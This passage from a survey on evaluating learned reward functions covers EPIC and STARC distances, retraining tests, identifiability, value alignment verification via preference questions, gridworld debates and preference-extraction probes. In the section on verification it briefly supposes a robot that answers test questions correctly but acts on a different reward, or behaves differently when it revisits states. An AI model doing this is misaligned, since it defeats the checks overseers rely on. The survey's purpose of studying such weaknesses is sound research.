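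Broad coverage can also mislead. On Armstrong's circular track, with 100 positions, 100 velocities and a discount rate of 0.9, the EPIC distance between a discomfort penalty of 10 and one of 1.5 is only about 0.005 if the designer weights every state and action equally. Away from the station, the two reward functions differ only in scale, which EPIC ignores. Only the moves that dock the rocket show how each function trades comfort against time, and just one move in 10,000 does so. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, but their limit includes a multiplier that becomes very large when the collection of moves includes few that matter. The distance of 0.005 therefore doesn't guarantee low regret.

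EPIC also ignores what can happen in a particular world. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function on moves unlike any it was trained on, where the rewards it assigns are unreliable.

Skalse and colleagues' alternative, STARC (short for standardised reward comparison), uses the world's rules of movement to compare two reward functions. It removes shaping and any differences in how the functions divide an action's reward among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. It then rescales both functions to a standard size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is small relative to the range of rewards available in that world, and a large distance guarantees that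 it is large.

In 49,152 comparisons across small random worlds, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. However, STARC's guarantee applies only to the world's current rules. For example, a lottery ticket that pays 10 half the time is equivalent to a certain 5 only while the odds stay at one half. A designer who wants to know how a learner will do in a changed world therefore has to recalculate STARC with the new rules. With EPIC, two reward functions at a distance of zero (measured over all possible moves) lead to the same best behaviour whatever the rules are.

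STARC is also hard to estimate in large worlds. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is 0. They estimated the distance to the reversed reward at 1.71, so the estimates still put the reward functions in a sensible order.

### Training a new agent on the answer

Most researchers test a learned reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. A bad result may mean only that the training failed. A good result can also mislead, because many algorithms train an agent and a reward function together, and that agent may do well even if the reward function is useless for training any other agent.

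Gleave and colleagues found this in their maze. The table gives the true reward that agents earned (closer to zero is better). The last two columns are for new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward function.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, mixed moves | Agent trained alongside it | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
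| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons of clips | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward depends on states only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on states and actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both versions of AIRL would have passed a test of only the agents trained alongside them. EPIC separates the good reward functions from the bad ones without training any agent, and that separation also holds in the maze with the moved wall. It doesn't measure how bad the bad ones are, since Mirage at 0.40 led to about the same result as AIRL at 0.89. Luck also affected the results in the last column, since agents trained on the true reward did slightly worse than agents trained on two imperfect copies of it.

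In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in learning from comparisons. On the simulated "cheetah", they gave the original agent between 1 million and 8 million steps of practice while it collected clips for comparison. With more practice, that agent performed better, but new agents trained with the learned reward function performed worse. This is probably because a skilled agent produces almost only good clips, so the reward function never learns to guide a beginner. A test that scored only the original agent would have favoured the reward function that worked worst for new agents.

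### Choosing settings that settle the question

The rocket's learner went wrong because it saw the pilot under only one level of urgency. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of ignorance from a harmless kind. No experiment can determine whether someone's rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but the choice affects no decision in any world, just as it doesn't matter whether a price is in dollars or cents. Experiments can remove the remaining uncertainty, if the experimenter is free to choose the worlds in which the demonstrator acts. Amin and Singh prove that the number of worlds needed grows only logarithmically. (A person who is indifferent to everything remains an exception, since any behaviour suits them.)

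In the rocket scenario, a few well-chosen settings are enough to estimate the pilot's discomfort penalty, which is the penalty for a hard acceleration. At square 37, the pilot gives up the gentle trip exactly when the urgency, or penalty for a turn, exceeds the discomfort penalty. Each flight therefore shows whether the discomfort penalty is below the urgency the experimenter chose. If the discomfort penalty is between 0 and 1,024, ten flights that each halve the remaining range will narrow it to within 1.

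Demonstrators who make Boltzmann-style errors reveal more in each setting. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two sufficiently different worlds, or one world with two discount rates, can then be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a weaker condition under which a learner can act well in new worlds without recovering the whole reward. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner picks the worlds.

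These results assume that the learner already knows how the demonstrator turns wants into actions, so they don't get around Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem about irrational people.

### A driving test for values

A designer who only needs to know whether a learner got the answer right can ask fewer questions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, which checks a driver in a few situations without finding out everything the driver thinks about roads. They call a robot aligned with a person in a given world if every policy that is best under the robot's reward function is also best under the person's.

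The test uses questions about which of two trajectories the robot prefers. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each correct answer rules out some combinations of weights. The designer works out which questions would rule out every misaligned combination, then removes any redundant questions.

One question for the urgent rocket would be whether the learner prefers 13 gentle turns or 9 turns with six hard accelerations. The learner with a discomfort penalty of 1.5 answers wrongly. A learner with a penalty of 4 answers correctly but would still fly badly, because it would choose the 10-turn trip. A better question offers 13 gentle turns or 12 turns with one hard acceleration. Any learner with a penalty below 5 gets this wrong, and any learner with a penalty above 5 flies gently, so the first question is redundant.

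In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on an island earns 50 points for reaching a green square, loses 1 on each white square, and loses 50 on each blue square, which represents water. Two questions are enough, one to check that the robot would rather reach the green square than wander over white ones, and the other to check that it prefers white squares to blue.

The method was also tested on simulated driving, where the person's preferences first had to be learned from that person's comparisons. With a simulated person, one six-question test classified every robot correctly. In a small pilot with real people's comparisons, accuracy fell to 72 percent, so errors in the answer key probably matter more here than the number of questions.

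The guarantee requires the robot to share the person's features and to act on the same reward function it uses to answer. A robot that gives good answers but acts on something else would still pass. Watching its actions in a few states doesn't fully solve this, because it might act differently the next time it reaches them. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built worlds are enough to check a rational robot across infinitely many others with the same states and rewards. However, the tester has to see everything the robot would do in both worlds.

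### The argument over gridworlds

All these calculations are easy because the worlds are tiny. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) defend such worlds as "minimal safety checks". They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares is unlikely to behave safely somewhere more complicated. In one of their worlds, an agent earns reward for reaching a goal, but a score it can't see also subtracts points if it pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out. This hidden score corresponds to the true reward in a test of preference inference. But Leike and colleagues left out the problem of learning rewards from people because they found it harder to express as a gridworld.

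In an online discussion in 2022, a critic advised people to stop working on these gridworlds. The critic thought they could show a safety problem but not its solution, which would probably need detailed human feedback and a detailed model of the world. Anyone can also work out in their head what will happen on such a simple grid, so the results are rarely surprising. As a rough standard, the critic suggested that a toy world is probably too simple to teach much if the Boltzmann model of human behaviour doesn't quickly fail in it. Better graphics alone wouldn't help, since a 3D world can still have a simple solution or a score on the screen.

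Another participant replied that a good solution must at least work on a small grid, because a method that fails there can't be trusted on a large problem. Someone else was less sure, because a method might need people to communicate a lot of detail to the AI, and a grid with a few possible moves leaves no room for that.

A small grid can meet the critic's standard, which is a good one. Alice walks past the doughnut shop on such a grid, and a learner that treats her lapse as random noise gets her preferences wrong. The claim about surprises is weaker, because three implementations of GAIL failed the tiny EarlyTerm task in opposite ways, and nobody would have discovered that by thinking about the algorithm.

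The argument that good methods must scale down also has a counterexample in the MindZero experiments described earlier, where Gemini 3 Flash sped up household tasks but not the plain grid of coloured blocks. Its failure on the small test revealed that it was poor at inferring goals from movement alone, but didn't predict failure in the larger world.

### Apples, monsters and tasks of the wrong difficulty

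One project's result didn't carry over when it moved from a gridworld to a 3D game. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained an agent to collect apples near a simulated human, who gets angry and starts taking them back if the agent collects too many. The agent can switch on an electric fence to scare the human away, but the fence carries a penalty, so the agent does best to switch it on only when the human is about to get angry. Wichers suspected that the agent would have to keep track of the human's mood, and that another system could read this mood from activity in the agent's neural network.

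He trained small networks on only 50 labelled examples to tell whether the human was content. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing scores 0.5).

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activity inside the trained agent | 0.93 |
| Picture of the world | 0.80 |
| Activity inside an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |

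The last row is a useful control because that agent had no reason to care whether the human was angry. Its internal activity was no more helpful than the picture.

Wichers, Volpato and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction of human preferences*, tested the idea again in a similar grid and in VizDoom, based on the shooting game Doom. On the grid, a classifier built from part of the trained agent again beat one given only the world as input. In VizDoom, the agent shared a room with an infected marine and a simulated human, who looked like a monster, and the classifier had to tell whether the human was attacking the agent or the marine. The agent's internal activity gave no advantage on this task, and the team stopped the project.

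A commenter suggested that some preferences are so easy to read from the surroundings that the agent can't add anything, while others are so hard that the agent doesn't learn them either. Only tasks in between can show whether the agent has learned something useful. A team member agreed, thought the apple grid was probably on the easy side, and said they had chosen the preferences mostly by intuition.

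The grid doesn't look too easy on Wichers's original figures, because the picture alone left a gap of 0.13 for the agent to fill. VizDoom is harder to judge. The target of the attack may have been obvious on the screen, the agent may never have needed to know it, or 50 examples may have been too few to extract it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Training one classifier on many more labelled pictures would have shown how much the screen reveals, and the agent without a penalty would have been as useful a control here as on the grid.

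### Do small results predict larger ones?

There is little evidence on how well results from small scenarios carry over to larger ones, and much of it is discouraging. McKinney and colleagues found that extra practice for the original agent made a reward function worse for new agents on the cheetah. They saw no significant effect of this kind in their small grids, so a designer who tested only on grids would have missed the fault.

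McKinney and colleagues found a different fault on a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, so the reward function's values there were largely arbitrary, and some new agents sought high rewards there that didn't exist. Averaging five reward networks removed the problem, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. They warn that this may not work at a larger scale. Similar failures occur in more complex tasks, but it is unclear whether they have the same cause.

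Rankings of methods can also change. RLSP outperformed the other methods in the rooms with vases and batteries, but when researchers adapted it to simulated robots, simply matching the snapshot did better on three of four tasks. The maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues is more encouraging, because the distances measured there correctly predicted which reward functions would fail after the wall moved. However, the experiment changed only the maze's layout and kept its size the same.

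Each of these studies compares only a few methods across two or three settings. A better check would run a dozen or more methods on a small suite such as DERAIL and on a much larger task, then measure how closely the two rankings agree. It would also need to report each small test separately, because some may predict failures on larger tasks well and others not at all.
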